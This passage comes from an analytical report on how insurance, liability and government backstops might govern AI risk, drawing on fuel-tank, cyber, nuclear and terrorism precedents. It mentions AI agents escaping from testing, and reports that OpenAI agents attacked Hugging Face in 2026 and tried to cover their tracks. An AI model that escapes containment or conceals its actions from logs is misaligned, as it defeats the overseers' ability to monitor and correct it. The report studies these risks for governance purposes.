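A few insurers and specialist firms now explicitly cover AI. They either add AI cover to an existing policy or sell a separate one for problems such as invented answers, leaked data and copyright infringement. Trout and colleagues report coverage limits of up to $50 million and describe the products as expensive, scarce and often narrow.

Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, compared 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions. They found that specialist insurers focus on different problems. Munich Re, for example, emphasises models whose performance declines over time, while Armilla emphasises invented answers and broader AI liability. The comparison relies on public descriptions, including marketing, so it shows what insurers say they cover rather than what they would pay for.

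Some cover may come to depend on certification. AIUC, Trout's employer, publishes a standard called AIUC-1 for businesses that use AI agents. A company must reach set scores in performance tests to earn a certificate, and evaluators repeat the tests every three months. AIUC-1 also prescribes safeguards. For example, it calls for filters that check whether sources support a response, and for citations that users can see, to guard against invented answers. AIUC revises the standard every quarter.

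Trout and colleagues compare AIUC-1 with ISO 42001, a management standard from the International Organization for Standardization (unrelated to Verisk's ISO). ISO 42001 requires a company to define and document how it checks its systems, but sets no scores and does not mention invented answers. It is easier to apply widely and needs revising less often, while AIUC-1 is more rigid and burdensome. Three AIUC employees helped write this comparison. They disclose the conflict of interest and say other co-authors checked the comparison for fairness.

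AIUC-1 could encourage deployers to test their agents more often, but it includes no controls for the companies that supply the underlying models. So a deployer could pass every AIUC-1 test even if its model supplier had not installed the safeguard in the running example.

### Cover for frontier developers

Trout names three kinds of policy that are especially relevant to frontier developers. Technology errors and omissions insurance might pay if a carelessly built agent gave false information or introduced a bug. General liability insurance might pay if an agent in a physical product injured someone or damaged property. Some cyber policies might pay if an agent created a security weakness, though Trout considers such coverage unusual. Trout does not say how much coverage any developer has bought.

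In 2025, insurance brokers generally expected existing policies to cover most of the AI harms that had occurred. New exclusions could change that quickly, and large accidents were probably uninsured already. Trout considers it almost certain that existing policies exclude war-like acts, nuclear or radiological harm, and failures of critical infrastructure. These policies also limit the total payment for each error. If the limit is $5 million and one error leads to 50 lawsuits, the insurer pays at most $5 million for all of them.

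An insurer that covers thousands of deployers can pay for the losses of a few with premiums from all of them. There are too few frontier developers to spread losses this way, so an insurer covering them would need to rely more on inspecting each one closely.

Deployers' insurance could still influence developers indirectly. Trout and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers tried to extract copyrighted books from several companies' models. The results varied widely between models of similar ability, apparently because their safeguards differed. If insurers charged deployers less for using the safer models, those models would be easier to sell, which would give developers a commercial reason to protect authors, who are third parties. The discount would not reward developers for preventing escapes during testing, because those accidents do not lead to claims against deployers.

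### Why AI is hard to price

Insurers normally estimate future losses from past ones, but AI changes too quickly for this to work well. According to Trout and colleagues, the length of the tasks that agents can complete alone doubles about every four months, which would be an eightfold increase during a one-year policy. Claims information can take a year or more to reach the people who set prices, and by then many customers have replaced the systems it describes.

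There is little information about what AI incidents cost, because companies settle many lawsuits privately and public incident databases rarely record costs. A study by the insurance broker Gallagher, reported by Insurance Journal, found that AI-related lawsuits rose 137% between 2024 and 2025. McMullin said that most AI litigation so far had concerned subjects such as intellectual property, privacy and discrimination. Those cases are of little use for estimating the cost of a model breaking out of a test.

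AIUC's own analysis of public data suggests that incidents per unit of use fell by about 80% from 2023 to 2025, but use grew so fast that the index of incidents still rose about fourfold. Trout and colleagues warn that the data are too noisy for strong conclusions, and they think the worst incidents are becoming more costly. In 2022 an Air Canada chatbot invented a refund policy. In 2025 Google faced a lawsuit from Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota solar company, over false statements in Google's AI search results that allegedly cost Wolf River contracts worth tens of millions of dollars.

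Many losses may also occur at once, because three companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, supply the models behind more than 80% of deployments. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 deployers, each with a 1% yearly chance of losing $1 million. If the losses are independent, the insurer can expect about 10 claims a year, and usually between 4 and 16. If all the deployers depend on one model and lose money only when it fails, the insurer will receive no claims in 99 years out of 100 and 1,000 claims in the remaining year. The average cost is $10 million a year in both cases, but in the second the insurer needs $1 billion available for the bad year.

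Leung and colleagues consider this the only truly new obstacle to insuring AI. They cite Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon, who argued that insurers might absorb a very large AI loss at one company but could not easily price a supplier's mistake that affected many customers. The danger may be smaller than the 80% figure suggests, because each supplier offers several models that fail in different ways, and most application developers keep a second supplier ready.

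Trout and colleagues hope that technical tests can partly replace historical data, because tests measure the current system rather than an old one. But most tests do not produce the figures an insurer needs. A benchmark can show that one model is more reliable than another without showing how much either will cost its users. A performance evaluation can measure failures per thousand tasks, but the insurer still has to estimate how often customers will assign those tasks and how much harm each failure will do.

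A safeguard's effect on rare accidents is even harder to measure. A test might show that the safeguard stops every attempt by a model to escape, without showing that it cuts the yearly chance of a $10 billion accident from 0.5% to 0.2%. If the insurer expected the chance to fall only to 0.35%, it could justify a discount of $15 million instead of $30 million, which would be too little for the developer to buy the safeguard.

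### Does an exclusion make anyone safer?

When a policy excludes a harm, the victim still has a legal claim, but the company that caused the harm must pay it itself. If the company cannot pay, the victim bears the loss. The exclusion's effect on safety therefore depends partly on the company's assets.

If an insurer that had charged a flat price stopped covering AI, a strictly liable developer with $20 billion would again bear the whole loss and have a reason to install the safeguard. A developer with $5 billion would still not install the safeguard, and its victims would also lose the insurance payout. A small deployer with few assets might not change its behaviour either.

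A company also has to know about an exclusion before it can respond to it. Rosanes warns that some businesses may have gaps in their cover that their brokers have not yet found. Once an insurer excludes AI, it no longer has a financial reason to inspect a customer's AI systems or suggest improvements.

Exclusions could do more for safety if they led companies to buy specialist cover that came with tests and conditions. Munich Re's head of AI insurance expects exclusions to create demand for such cover. However, *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) reported in August that no state-licensed ("admitted") insurer offered a replacement for the excluded cover. Even companies that could afford specialist policies would still be uninsured for large losses. It is too early to measure any effect on accidents, since Verisk's forms became available only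 in January 2026. A deployer that cannot replace its cover has a new reason to demand that its AI supplier accept the risk by contract.

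## Whether insurers have made other industries safer

Insurers have covered fires, cars, surgery and computer networks for much longer than AI, and scholars disagree about whether this improved safety. "Regulation by insurance" is the idea that an insurer can do part of a regulator's job.

### The general argument

Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue argued for the idea in *Outsourcing Regulation* (2012). As Trout summarises it, an insurer has to work out how likely a harm is and which precautions are worth having, as a regulator does, and establish who caused what after an accident, like a court.

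Insurers can profit from preventing accidents, even though accidents create the demand for insurance. Once an insurer has sold a policy at a fixed price, it keeps whatever it saves by preventing a claim. Lower losses also let it cut prices and take customers from its rivals, and large companies often buy insurance partly for the safety advice that comes with it.

In *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* (2022), Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz give reasons to doubt that insurers make industries safer. One is that rivals can benefit from an insurer's spending on safety. Suppose an insurer spends $5 million learning how to prevent a certain kind of accident and then teaches its customers. A rival that spent nothing can offer these safer customers a lower price. The customers might also decide they need less insurance. Abraham and Schwarcz accept that specialised insurers can still be good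 at reducing losses.

Insurers in fields other than cyber insurance have also helped customers avoid liability instead of preventing harm. Trout cites research showing that insurers covering discrimination claims mostly coached employers to avoid lawsuits and did much less to improve the workplace. Other researchers found that insurers of company directors often did nothing meaningful about misconduct.

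### Fuel tanks and factories

The best evidence that insurers can prevent accidents comes from American petrol stations. In the late 1980s the federal government began requiring owners of underground fuel tanks to have cover of at least $1 million for each leak. Michigan, Illinois and Indiana set up public funds that met this requirement for a flat fee, typically about $100 a tank each year, whether the tank was new fibreglass or rusting steel.

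By the mid-1990s the Michigan and Illinois funds were insolvent. Illinois raised its fuel tax to rescue its fund, but Michigan closed its fund to new claims, and owners there had to buy private insurance from July 1995. In *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort*, Yin, Kunreuther and White (2011) used this difference and records of about 236,000 tanks to test whether private insurance prevented leaks.

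Private insurers charged more for riskier tanks. One large insurer's basic price ran from $185 a year for a new double-walled tank to $1,850 for a single-walled tank more than 35 years old. At those prices, a station with three 25-year-old tanks could save about $3,300 in premiums by replacing them a year early. Doing the work a year early would cost the owner about $2,700, mostly in interest. An owner in a state fund faced the same cost but saved nothing on premiums, and so had a reason to wait.

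| State | Cover from mid-1995 | Yearly leaks per 100 sites, 1990–94 | Yearly leaks per 100 sites, 1996–2003 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | Private insurance, priced by risk | 6.51 | 2.56 | 61% |
| Illinois | State fund, flat fee | 5.23 | 2.82 | 46% |
| Indiana | State fund, flat fee | 3.62 | 1.84 | 49% |

Leaks fell in all three states, partly because owners had to upgrade or close old tanks by a federal deadline in December 1998. Yin and colleagues estimate that the switch to private insurance prevented about 3,200 further leaks in Michigan over eight years and saved about $400 million in clean-up costs. They assume that without the switch, Michigan's leak rate would have fallen by the same number of percentage points as Illinois's. But Michigan's rate started higher and had further to fall. If it would instead have fallen by the same proportion as Illinois's, the switch prevented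 about 2,000 leaks, which is still a large benefit.

About half of Michigan's advantage over Illinois came from stations that stayed open throughout. The rest came from stations that eventually closed, which in Michigan were unusually likely to leak. Similar shares of stations closed in both states, so private insurance seems to have affected which stations closed more than how many. Texas's bonding rule for oil companies also worked partly by removing the worst operators.

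Michigan's insurers enforced technical standards more firmly than the state funds did. One federal official said that fund administrators hesitated to withhold money from owners who had broken the rules, because the pollution would then stay in the ground. Private insurers often turned such owners away. When the federal deadline passed, the number of active stations dropped abruptly in Illinois but not in Michigan, where most of the substandard ones had already closed or upgraded.

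Owners with private insurance might have hidden leaks, since reporting one raised their premiums by 10% to 20%. Yin and colleagues think this is unlikely to explain the result, because owners who hid a leak risked a fine of $11,000 a day and inspectors checked the soil whenever an owner removed a tank. Still, the study includes only one state that made the switch, and something else could have changed there. The researchers wanted others to repeat the work in the nine states that later closed their own funds.

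The study shows the advantage of pricing cover by risk over charging everyone the same, but it compares only these two kinds of cover, so it does not show that having insurance made stations safer than having none. The judgment-proof problem is one reason to expect that it did. *Can Environmental Insurance Succeed Where Other Strategies Fail?* (Yin, Pfaff and Kunreuther, 2011) finds that insurance can work even where small firms escape fines by declaring bankruptcy.

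Pollution insurance has had less success in China, which has made it compulsory in some high-risk industries. Trout cites two studies. Shiyi Chen and colleagues (2022) found evidence of moral hazard, with insurance apparently worsening companies' environmental performance. Beibei Shi and colleagues (2023) found an improvement, but Trout considers it weak at best.

Trout suggests that insurance works better against catastrophic pollution than against frequent, minor pollution, and counts tank leaks as catastrophic. A bad leak could bankrupt a small station, but the average clean-up cost $125,000 and American tanks had about 6,300 new leaks a year, so these accidents were neither rare nor enormous. How well insurers can judge the risk may matter more than whether the accidents are catastrophic. An insurer could learn most of what it needed to know about a tank from its age, material and history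 of leaks, while a factory can pollute in many more ways.

### Fires, cars and operating theatres

Supporters of regulation by insurance often point to past successes. *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026) describes how fire insurers in eighteenth-century Philadelphia encouraged people to build in brick and helped improve firefighting equipment. A homeowner who fireproofs a house also protects the neighbours but gets nothing for protecting them, whereas an insurer that covers the whole street has fewer claims to pay when fires do not spread.

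In *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, Trout, Dattani and Kvist go further and credit Benjamin Franklin's insurance scheme with solving Philadelphia's fire crisis through market incentives instead of regulation. All three have worked for AIUC. They don't compare Philadelphia with a city that had no such scheme, and it might have rebuilt in brick anyway after enough fires.

Insurers founded Underwriters Laboratories in 1894 to deal with the new fire hazard from electricity. They paid for standards and certificates for electrical equipment, so they did not have to inspect every lamp and switch themselves. Joint funding also eased the problem that Abraham and Schwarcz describe, because rivals shared the cost of the research as well as its benefits. This is good evidence that competing insurers can cooperate on safety, but much weaker evidence of how many fires they prevented, for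 which Trout gives no figure.

Car insurers cooperated in a similar way through the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which crash-tests cars and publishes the results. Insurers began developing crash tests long before the federal road safety agency did, and they lobbied for compulsory airbags. Trout says this work contributed to a 90% fall in deaths per mile over the twentieth century, but also dates the work from after the Second World War, so part of the fall came before it. Better roads, seat belts and emergency medicine also saved lives, so the total fall doesn't measure the insurers' contribution.

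Studies of individual drivers have mixed results. Yizhou Jin and Shoshana Vasserman found that Americans who let an insurer monitor their driving in return for a possible discount were already safer than average, and became 30% safer once the monitoring started. But Alma Cohen and Rajeev Dehejia found strong evidence of moral hazard when more drivers took out insurance. Both results can be true, because insurance can make drivers less careful in general while monitoring restores some of that care among those who accept it.

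In anaesthesia, insurers helped mainly by providing information. The Closed Claims Project pooled records of closed malpractice claims so that doctors could look for patterns too rare for one hospital to notice. According to Trout and colleagues, the resulting best practices helped cause a sharp fall in deaths and made insurance easier to get. Claims records show how patients were harmed but leave out operations that went well, so they cannot show how far the death rate fell, or how much of the fall came from better monitors and drugs.

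Law played a large part in several of these successes. Airbags spread because the government required them, and the fuel-tank insurers had customers because federal rules required insurance. Trout makes a similar point about American factories. State laws in the 1910s required employers to pay for workers' injuries even without proof of negligence, and insurers then sent in inspectors and safety engineers. Injury rates fell by half between 1926 and 1945, but the Depression and a world war also changed what factories made and who worked in them during those years.

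### Why cyber insurance disappointed

Cyber insurance is the closest precedent for AI, and many people once expected it to make companies more secure. In *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI*, Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) describe a roundtable that the US Department of Homeland Security held in October 2012. Officials hoped insurers would use their claims data to learn which security measures worked and give discounts to companies that adopted them. Insurers could revise their policies every year, while a regulation might take many years to pass.

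The cyber insurance market grew, but Schwarcz and Wolff conclude that it did little to strengthen security. Most insurers relied on long questionnaires instead of technical inspections. A company could truthfully answer that it used multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login, even if it had forgotten to turn it on for some old accounts. Insurers that wanted to inspect companies more closely risked losing customers to less demanding rivals.

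Because cyber insurers could not judge a company's security, most based its premium on its revenue and industry. A company that improved its defences therefore paid about the same as before. This was much the same mistake the state tank funds had made, although cyber insurers' prices did vary with the size of the business.

Insurers also lacked data. Few laws required companies to report incidents other than breaches of personal information, and criminals changed their methods as defences improved. In 2019 and 2020 insurers received a surge of claims over ransomware, which locks files until the victim pays. They had not expected this, and many customers' premiums doubled or tripled, according to *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025), by the same two scholars.

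Some of the missing data existed, but lawyers kept it confidential. For *Lessons Lost* (2023), Woods, Böhme and colleagues interviewed 69 people, including 28 lawyers, 20 technical investigators and 16 people from the insurance business. A company that discovers a break-in usually calls its insurer's hotline, which a law firm typically runs. The lawyers then direct the technical investigation, because American courts may keep an investigator's findings confidential if the work helps a lawyer give legal advice.

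Woods and colleagues found that these lawyers often tell investigators not to write a formal report or list the steps that would prevent another attack. Some edit reports to obscure the cause. *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023), which appears to draw on the same interviews, adds that lawyers often refuse to give written findings even to the insurer. An insurer that pays for an investigation may therefore never learn which safeguard failed.

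The interviews are strong evidence of what lawyers do, but they are not evidence of how many later break-ins resulted. Some participants also defended the system. Insurers agree prices and contracts with investigators in advance, so a victim doesn't have to negotiate during a crisis and pays less for expert help.

### Trout's reply

Trout accepts much of this history but thinks cyber insurers have begun to learn from it. Many now scan their customers' systems continuously instead of relying on a yearly questionnaire, and cloud companies supply some of the information. Insurers also now require many of the same protections, such as multi-factor authentication and software that monitors each computer for signs of attack. These changes directly address the problem that insurers can't see the precautions their customers take, although Trout doesn't estimate how many attacks they have prevented.

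Trout also argues that the industry as a whole prices cyber risk well. In 2017 the NotPetya attack cost insurers about $3 billion, yet their claims that year came to only 32.4% of premiums. Trout blames the pandemic for the sharp rise in claims in 2020 and 2021, and insurers in many other lines had also failed to foresee it. That cannot be the full explanation if Schwarcz and Wolff are right that the ransomware surge began in 2019. A low ratio of claims to premiums also shows that insurers charged enough to cover their losses, but their customers could still have been careless.

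Another argument is that even crude premiums can discourage risky activity. Suppose the developer in the running example pays $50 million a year for full cover, and the premium is proportional to the number of dangerous tests it runs. Doubling the tests would cost it another $50 million, so it would run the extra ones only if they were worth at least that much. It would still get no discount for the $20 million safeguard.

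This benefit is real, but it depends on what the insurer bases its premiums on. Cyber insurers use revenue, but the 2026 break-ins happened during tests of models that were not yet on sale, and a developer's revenue is a poor guide to how many such tests it runs.

The two sides largely agree about the hiding of evidence. Trout thinks only a change in the law can stop it, through clearer liability and duties to disclose. Schwarcz and Wolff also want compulsory incident reporting, though they would put regulation ahead of liability and insurance. They note that Congress did not pass a general reporting law for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure until 2022, ten years after the roundtable. They do not want to lose another decade waiting for insurers to collect data about AI.

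### Where AI fits

Insurers do more to improve safety when they can see whether a customer has taken precautions, have plenty of losses to learn from, keep the benefit of their own research, and don't face attackers who adapt to their advice. These conditions help explain why insurance has improved safety more for fuel tanks than for cybersecurity.

| Risk | Can insurers see the precautions? | Are there enough losses to learn from? | Can insurers keep the benefit of research? | Does an attacker adapt? |
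|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaking fuel tanks | Yes, from the tank's age and material | Yes, thousands a year | They needed little, because safer tanks were already on sale | No |
| Car crashes | Yes, through crash tests | Yes | Yes, by sharing the cost | No |
| Hacking | Partly, and better since scanning began | Many incidents stayed secret | Often not, because rivals can copy it | Yes |
| Accidents by AI agents | Partly, by testing the agent and its containment | Not yet | Perhaps, if one insurer covers most developers | Not usually, though an agent may conceal what it does |
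| Criminal misuse of AI | Partly | No, and many cases are hard to trace | Often not | Yes |

These conditions come from a handful of cases, mostly chosen by people with a view to defend, so they are only a rough guide. Kidnap insurance shows that insurers can sometimes cope with determined criminals. Ransom policies could encourage kidnapping, and Trout reports that insurers have made serious efforts to prevent this. Researchers credit the small number of firms in the market, which makes it easier to keep to common rules.

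#### Accidents by agents

Accidents by AI agents are a more promising case for insurers than hacking. Hacking is almost always deliberate, and hackers change tactics to get around new safeguards. AI systems can also cause harm by mistake, when nobody is trying to defeat the safeguards. Schwarcz and Wolff accept that this could in theory make AI accidents easier to predict, but they expect the speed of AI development to cancel the advantage in all but a few narrow uses. They are more hopeful about self-driving cars, whose crashes are frequent and hard to hide.

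Technical tests can partly make up for the shortage of data on past accidents. Trout points out that nobody can safely push a working nuclear plant towards a meltdown as a test, but red-teamers can attack an AI system at little cost. But the history of cyber insurance suggests that customers may resist such close inspection when a rival insurer only asks them to fill in a form.

Tests are also less reliable if the agent works against them. Trout's comparison with hacking assumes that AI systems are not scheming against their creators. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 reportedly tried to cover their tracks, as a human intruder would. An insurer that relied on an agent's own logs could underestimate the danger.

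Frontier developers are so few that one insurer could cover most of them and keep much of the benefit of its safety research. But negligence law could give that insurer a reason to resist a new precaution. If one developer adopted the $20 million safeguard, industry custom would begin to shift, and the insurer's other customers would become easier to sue for leaving it out. Trout expects such an insurer to bring careless companies up to the usual standard without necessarily raising that standard. Strict liability would remove this problem, because liability would no longer depend on custom.

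#### Misuse by criminals

Criminal misuse looks much more like the risks that cyber insurers cover. If a developer blocks one way of getting dangerous help from its model, criminals will probably look for another or move to a competitor's model. The insurer would then have fewer claims from that developer, but the public might be no safer.

The losses are also hard to trace to AI. Schwarcz and Wolff note that if a thief uses a chatbot to find a software flaw and write code to exploit it, the victim and its insurer may never learn that AI was involved. The insurer then cannot account for AI's role when it sets prices. The developer's own liability insurer has even less reason to act, because courts may decide that the developer owed the victim no duty of care.

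Insurers have less influence on safety when harm comes years after a policy ends, as it could if someone steals an AI model or downloads a published one. Asbestos insurers faced a similar delay. Workers breathed in the dust in the 1950s and 1960s, but the expensive lawsuits came decades later, too late for higher premiums to change how anyone had handled it.

Insurers could do more to prevent the theft of a model. A developer's access controls are much like those of any other company with valuable secrets, and cyber insurers already know how to check some of them. An insurer could require these controls as a condition of cover without predicting what a thief would do with the model.

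## Compulsory insurance and government backstops for catastrophes

Specialist AI policies currently pay out at most about $50 million. Covering the $10 billion accident in the running example would take 200 times that amount, and neither developers nor insurers have much reason to arrange that much cover on their own.

A developer with $5 billion of assets has no financial reason to insure against the full $10 billion loss, because half of the premium would pay for compensation that the developer could not have given victims itself.

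Insurers also have reasons not to cover AI catastrophes. According to Trout, a risk is easy to insure when there are many customers with independent losses, the losses are accidental and easy to identify, someone can calculate the odds, and the premium is affordable. An AI catastrophe could be accidental, but there are only a few frontier developers and nobody can calculate the odds. Insurers usually enter a new market by selling small policies and learning from the claims, but the first claim for a catastrophe could ruin the insurer.

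Insurers told Trout that a few of them might sell a frontier developer up to a few hundred million dollars of catastrophe cover, for an annual premium of 6% to 10% of the limit. Cover of $300 million would therefore cost $18 million to $30 million a year. If the yearly chance of an accident is 0.5%, the insurer would expect to pay out $1.5 million a year, so most of the premium would be a charge for uncertainty. Trout expects that few insurers, if any, would offer much more than $500 million.

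Private insurers cover larger losses in older industries. Airlines and nuclear operators have policies worth a few billion dollars, and some companies combine several policies. Trout estimates that any one company could buy at most about $20 billion of coverage. American property and casualty insurers have a combined surplus of about $1.1 trillion, which has to protect all their customers. They could in principle cover the accident in the running example, but not a loss on the scale of COVID-19.

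### How the United States insures nuclear accidents

Nuclear power once posed the same problem. American utilities largely refused to build reactors without affordable insurance, which insurers would not sell. Congress responded with the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) explains who would pay today for harm to the public.

| Layer | Who pays | How much |
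|---|---|---|
| First | The private insurer of the site where the accident happened | Up to $500 million |
| Second | The operators of all 95 reactors in the scheme, after the accident | Up to about $158 million per reactor, or $15 billion in total, plus a possible 5% surcharge |
| Third | Whoever Congress chooses, if it approves further payment | No set amount |

The first two layers total about $16.3 billion, including the surcharge, and the Act caps the industry's liability at that amount. Trout and colleagues describe the government as the third layer, but the Act neither commits the government to pay nor specifies a source for the money.

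The government's part was once much larger, according to a 2021 report to Congress by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors. In 1957 private insurers could provide only $60 million, and the government promised another $500 million. In 1975 Congress began to replace this promise with charges on the industry. By November 1982 there were 80 large reactors, enough for the charges to replace it completely for reactors of that size.

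The Act also channels liability: it makes the reactor's operator responsible for everyone's claims, even if a supplier's faulty valve caused the accident, so victims don't have to work out which company was at fault. After a severe release of radiation, the operator also gives up most of its legal defences. Insurers can put all the cover they are willing to offer into the operator's policy, because every other American property and liability policy excludes nuclear accidents.

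The charge for the second layer is the same for every reactor. A $10 billion accident would leave $9.5 billion after the first layer, or $100 million per reactor. A company with one reactor would owe $100 million whether the accident happened at its own plant or at one 2,000 miles away. Each company therefore gains little directly from its own care but has good reason to watch the others. Friedman's proposal for shared liability would have much the same effect among AI developers.

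No accident has cost enough to reach the second layer. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 cost the insurers about $71 million in claims and legal expenses. According to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, the insurers advanced living expenses to families who had left the area, some of whom later sent back the money they had not spent. This is good evidence that the first layer works. Money from the second would arrive more slowly. No operator has to pay more than $24.7 million per reactor in any year, so collecting the full amount would take more than six years.

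### Inspectors, surcharges and a mutual

One pool of insurance companies, American Nuclear Insurers, writes all the liability policies for American reactors. It employs nuclear engineers, who inspect each plant and give it a rating that can add a surcharge to its premium. American Nuclear Insurers' *Engineering for Safety* says the engineers also recommend ways to prevent accidents and limit the damage. Trout reports that the ratings correlate with the NRC's findings and with a safety index that the industry usually keeps private. The ratings therefore seem to reflect real differences in safety, though the correlation does not show how much safer the engineers make the plants.

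The surcharges probably matter little. A site with one reactor pays an average of about $1.1 million a year. If the rating changed that by 40%, the most that Trout and colleagues report, the difference would be about $440,000, which is small for a nuclear plant. The inspectors' advice and the threat of losing the insurance an operator needs to run a reactor are probably stronger influences.

Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, gives much of the credit for nuclear safety to two bodies that the utilities run. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited is a mutual, an insurer owned by the firms it insures. All its members must join the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants and spreads good practice. When one utility ignored warnings, the institute sent them to the utility's board and to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), and the utility's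 chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs.

The mutual can demand up to ten times a member's annual premium after a large loss. According to InsuranceNewsNet's *AM Best Affirms Credit Ratings of Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited and Subsidiary*, members must have a good credit rating or provide collateral so that they can pay. The mutual has never used this power.

The mutual is a weaker precedent for AI than it first appears. It provides the insurance that nuclear utilities must carry for cleaning up their own sites, while the separate pool covers harm to the public. A meltdown that hurts the neighbours also wrecks the plant, so utilities have a reason to prevent it even if they care only about their own losses. An AI agent that escapes and attacks strangers may not damage its developer's property, so the developer may have less reason to prevent it.

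### Is the cap a subsidy?

Critics call the cap on liability a subsidy, because it lowers the nuclear industry's insurance costs and protects it from part of the cost of the worst accidents. Supporters reply that victims are assured of money they might not get from an ordinary lawsuit. The industry still considers the cap essential for building new reactors.

Accidents could exceed the cap. For its 2021 report, the NRC collected operators' own estimates of what the most extreme accident at each plant would cost outside the plant. The estimates ranged from about $6 billion to $57 billion. At the top of that range, the $16.3 billion cap would pay for 29% of the damage. The NRC puts the damage from the 2011 Fukushima disaster in Japan at more than $200 billion. The Congressional Research Service calculates that the American cap for a similar accident, with three reactors releasing radiation,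 would be $47.8 billion.

Trout's 2024 paper on the nuclear precedent defends a cap on AI developers' liability. It proposes that frontier developers carry strict and exclusive liability, up to the cap, for events that cause a catastrophe or easily could have. A company's assets already limit what it can pay, so if the cap is well above those assets and the company has to insure up to it, victims get more than they would without the cap. Trout also doubts that a cap much above $200 billion would make developers any more careful.

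This argument is convincing for a start-up with $5 billion, but less so for Alphabet or Microsoft, which could pay far more. A $16 billion cap would subsidize either company by letting it keep money that its victims could otherwise have collected. Even a $200 billion cap could protect Anthropic's shareholders, because the company's market value is several times that amount.

Exclusive liability also has a drawback, because a bank would have less reason to limit an AI agent's access to its accounts if only the developer had to pay for any harm. The law could reduce this problem by letting the developer recover money from careless customers.

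### What happened to terrorism insurance

Before September 2001, American insurers typically covered terrorism in ordinary commercial policies at no extra charge, even after attacks that had cost hundreds of millions of dollars. The attacks of 11 September cost insurers $32.5 billion, and insurers quickly excluded terrorism or raised their prices. At O'Hare Airport in Chicago, the price per dollar of cover rose more than 275-fold.

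The withdrawal affected businesses far from New York. Banks had made insurance a condition of their loans, so major building projects stopped and airlines grounded aircraft. The federal government created the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program as a backstop, promising to pay losses above a set level. Private insurers returned to the market.

Trout and colleagues credit the programme with that recovery but call it a straight subsidy, and they cite evidence that it created moral hazard. The nuclear scheme makes the industry pay the first $16 billion and has earned the government modest net income. A backstop for AI could follow either model, but the nuclear one gives companies more reason to be careful.

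The same researchers fear that AI could repeat the events of 2001, because most insurance for AI agents is silent cover that insurers have not priced. They suggest that in the worst case, a catastrophe with $100 billion of direct damage could cost the economy several trillion dollars, partly because insurers would withdraw. That implies a total cost at least twenty times the direct damage. They estimate that the 2001 attacks cost about $150 billion in total in 2026 dollars, less than three times the $56 billion of direct loss of life and property.

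### Which catastrophes can insurers price?

Trout examined how well insurers had priced cyberattacks, pandemics, nuclear accidents and terrorism, and found that they did fairly well with known hazards, even when unsure of the odds, but badly with hazards they had not considered. Life insurers had long included pandemics in their models and came through COVID-19 in good shape. Insurers that covered businesses for lost income had not expected long lockdowns, and some had to pay because courts read their vague exclusions narrowly.

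Nuclear insurers estimated the odds of an accident better than the government did. A 1981 study inferred from their premiums that they expected serious damage to a reactor core about once in 400 years of a reactor's operation. The latest government-commissioned estimate at the time was once in 20,000 years. A 1992 study of actual incidents found that the insurers' figure was more accurate.

This record is encouraging but limited. A premium also covers expenses and uncertainty, so the insurers may have been right partly because they were cautious. American nuclear insurance has been profitable for decades, but no accident has produced a really large claim, so it would have been profitable even at the wrong price. A hazard is also easy to call "unforeseen" after insurers have lost money on it. Trout adds that governments and markets failed to foresee the 2001 attacks too, so the insurers' record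 does not show that anyone else would do better.

If Trout is right, insurers have done much of the work of pricing a danger once they have identified it. Because of the break-ins of 2026, every insurer now knows about the hazard of escapes from testing. Trout would also require insurers to search systematically for new threats, perhaps with the government's help.

### Designs for AI

Several proposals would create coverage for AI catastrophes. They differ most in who estimates the probability of a catastrophe and in what a developer could do to pay less.

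| Design | Who estimates the odds | How a developer could pay less | Who pays above the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad, shallow mandate | Competing insurers, mainly by waiting for claims | Do less business, or insure itself through a subsidiary | The developer if it can, otherwise the victims |
| Narrow, deep mandate | One mutual or pool that covers every frontier developer | Adopt the safeguards that its inspectors want | The same, unless the government adds a backstop |
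| Weil's combination | Insurers for losses they can cover, juries for the rest | Satisfy the insurer and avoid near misses | Mostly the victims, though near-miss damages charge the developer in advance |
| Catastrophe bonds | Investors | Convince investors that the risk is low | The insurer or developer, because a bond pays only a fixed sum |
| State insurer | A survey of experts, including developers | Train smaller models, or convince the experts | The government, as far as it is able |

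#### Two kinds of mandate

Trout warns against a broad, shallow mandate that would require many developers and deployers to carry about $100 million of cover for all sorts of harm. Insurers would compete for the business, exclude catastrophes if the law let them, and make little effort to study each customer. With a limit that low, no premium discount could come close to covering a $20 million safeguard.

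The largest companies would avoid even that much scrutiny by using a captive, a subsidiary that insures only its parent. Alphabet and Microsoft already have captives. A captive would be unlikely to challenge an overconfident parent, and the premium would stay within the group.

Trout prefers a mandate that would require only the few frontier developers to insure, and only against named catastrophes, but with at least $2 billion of cover. The policy could not exclude chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm, or attacks on critical infrastructure. Developers could not meet the requirement through captives, which are insurers they own themselves, and the insurer would need a high rating for financial strength.

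No insurer sells such a policy, so the government would first encourage developers to form a mutual. If the developers failed to agree, the government would force insurance companies to cover them jointly, through a pool like the one nuclear insurers formed. Trout thinks the mutual would be cheaper, because it would return any surplus to its members. It could also borrow engineers from the developers, who know the most about the systems.

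Suppose the developer in the running example has $5 billion of assets and buys $2 billion of cover. A $10 billion accident would cost the insurer $2 billion and the developer $5 billion, and the victims would bear the remaining $3 billion. The safeguard would save the developer $15 million a year in expected payments from its own assets. If the insurer also passed on its full saving of $6 million, the developer would save $21 million a year, just enough to justify the safeguard.

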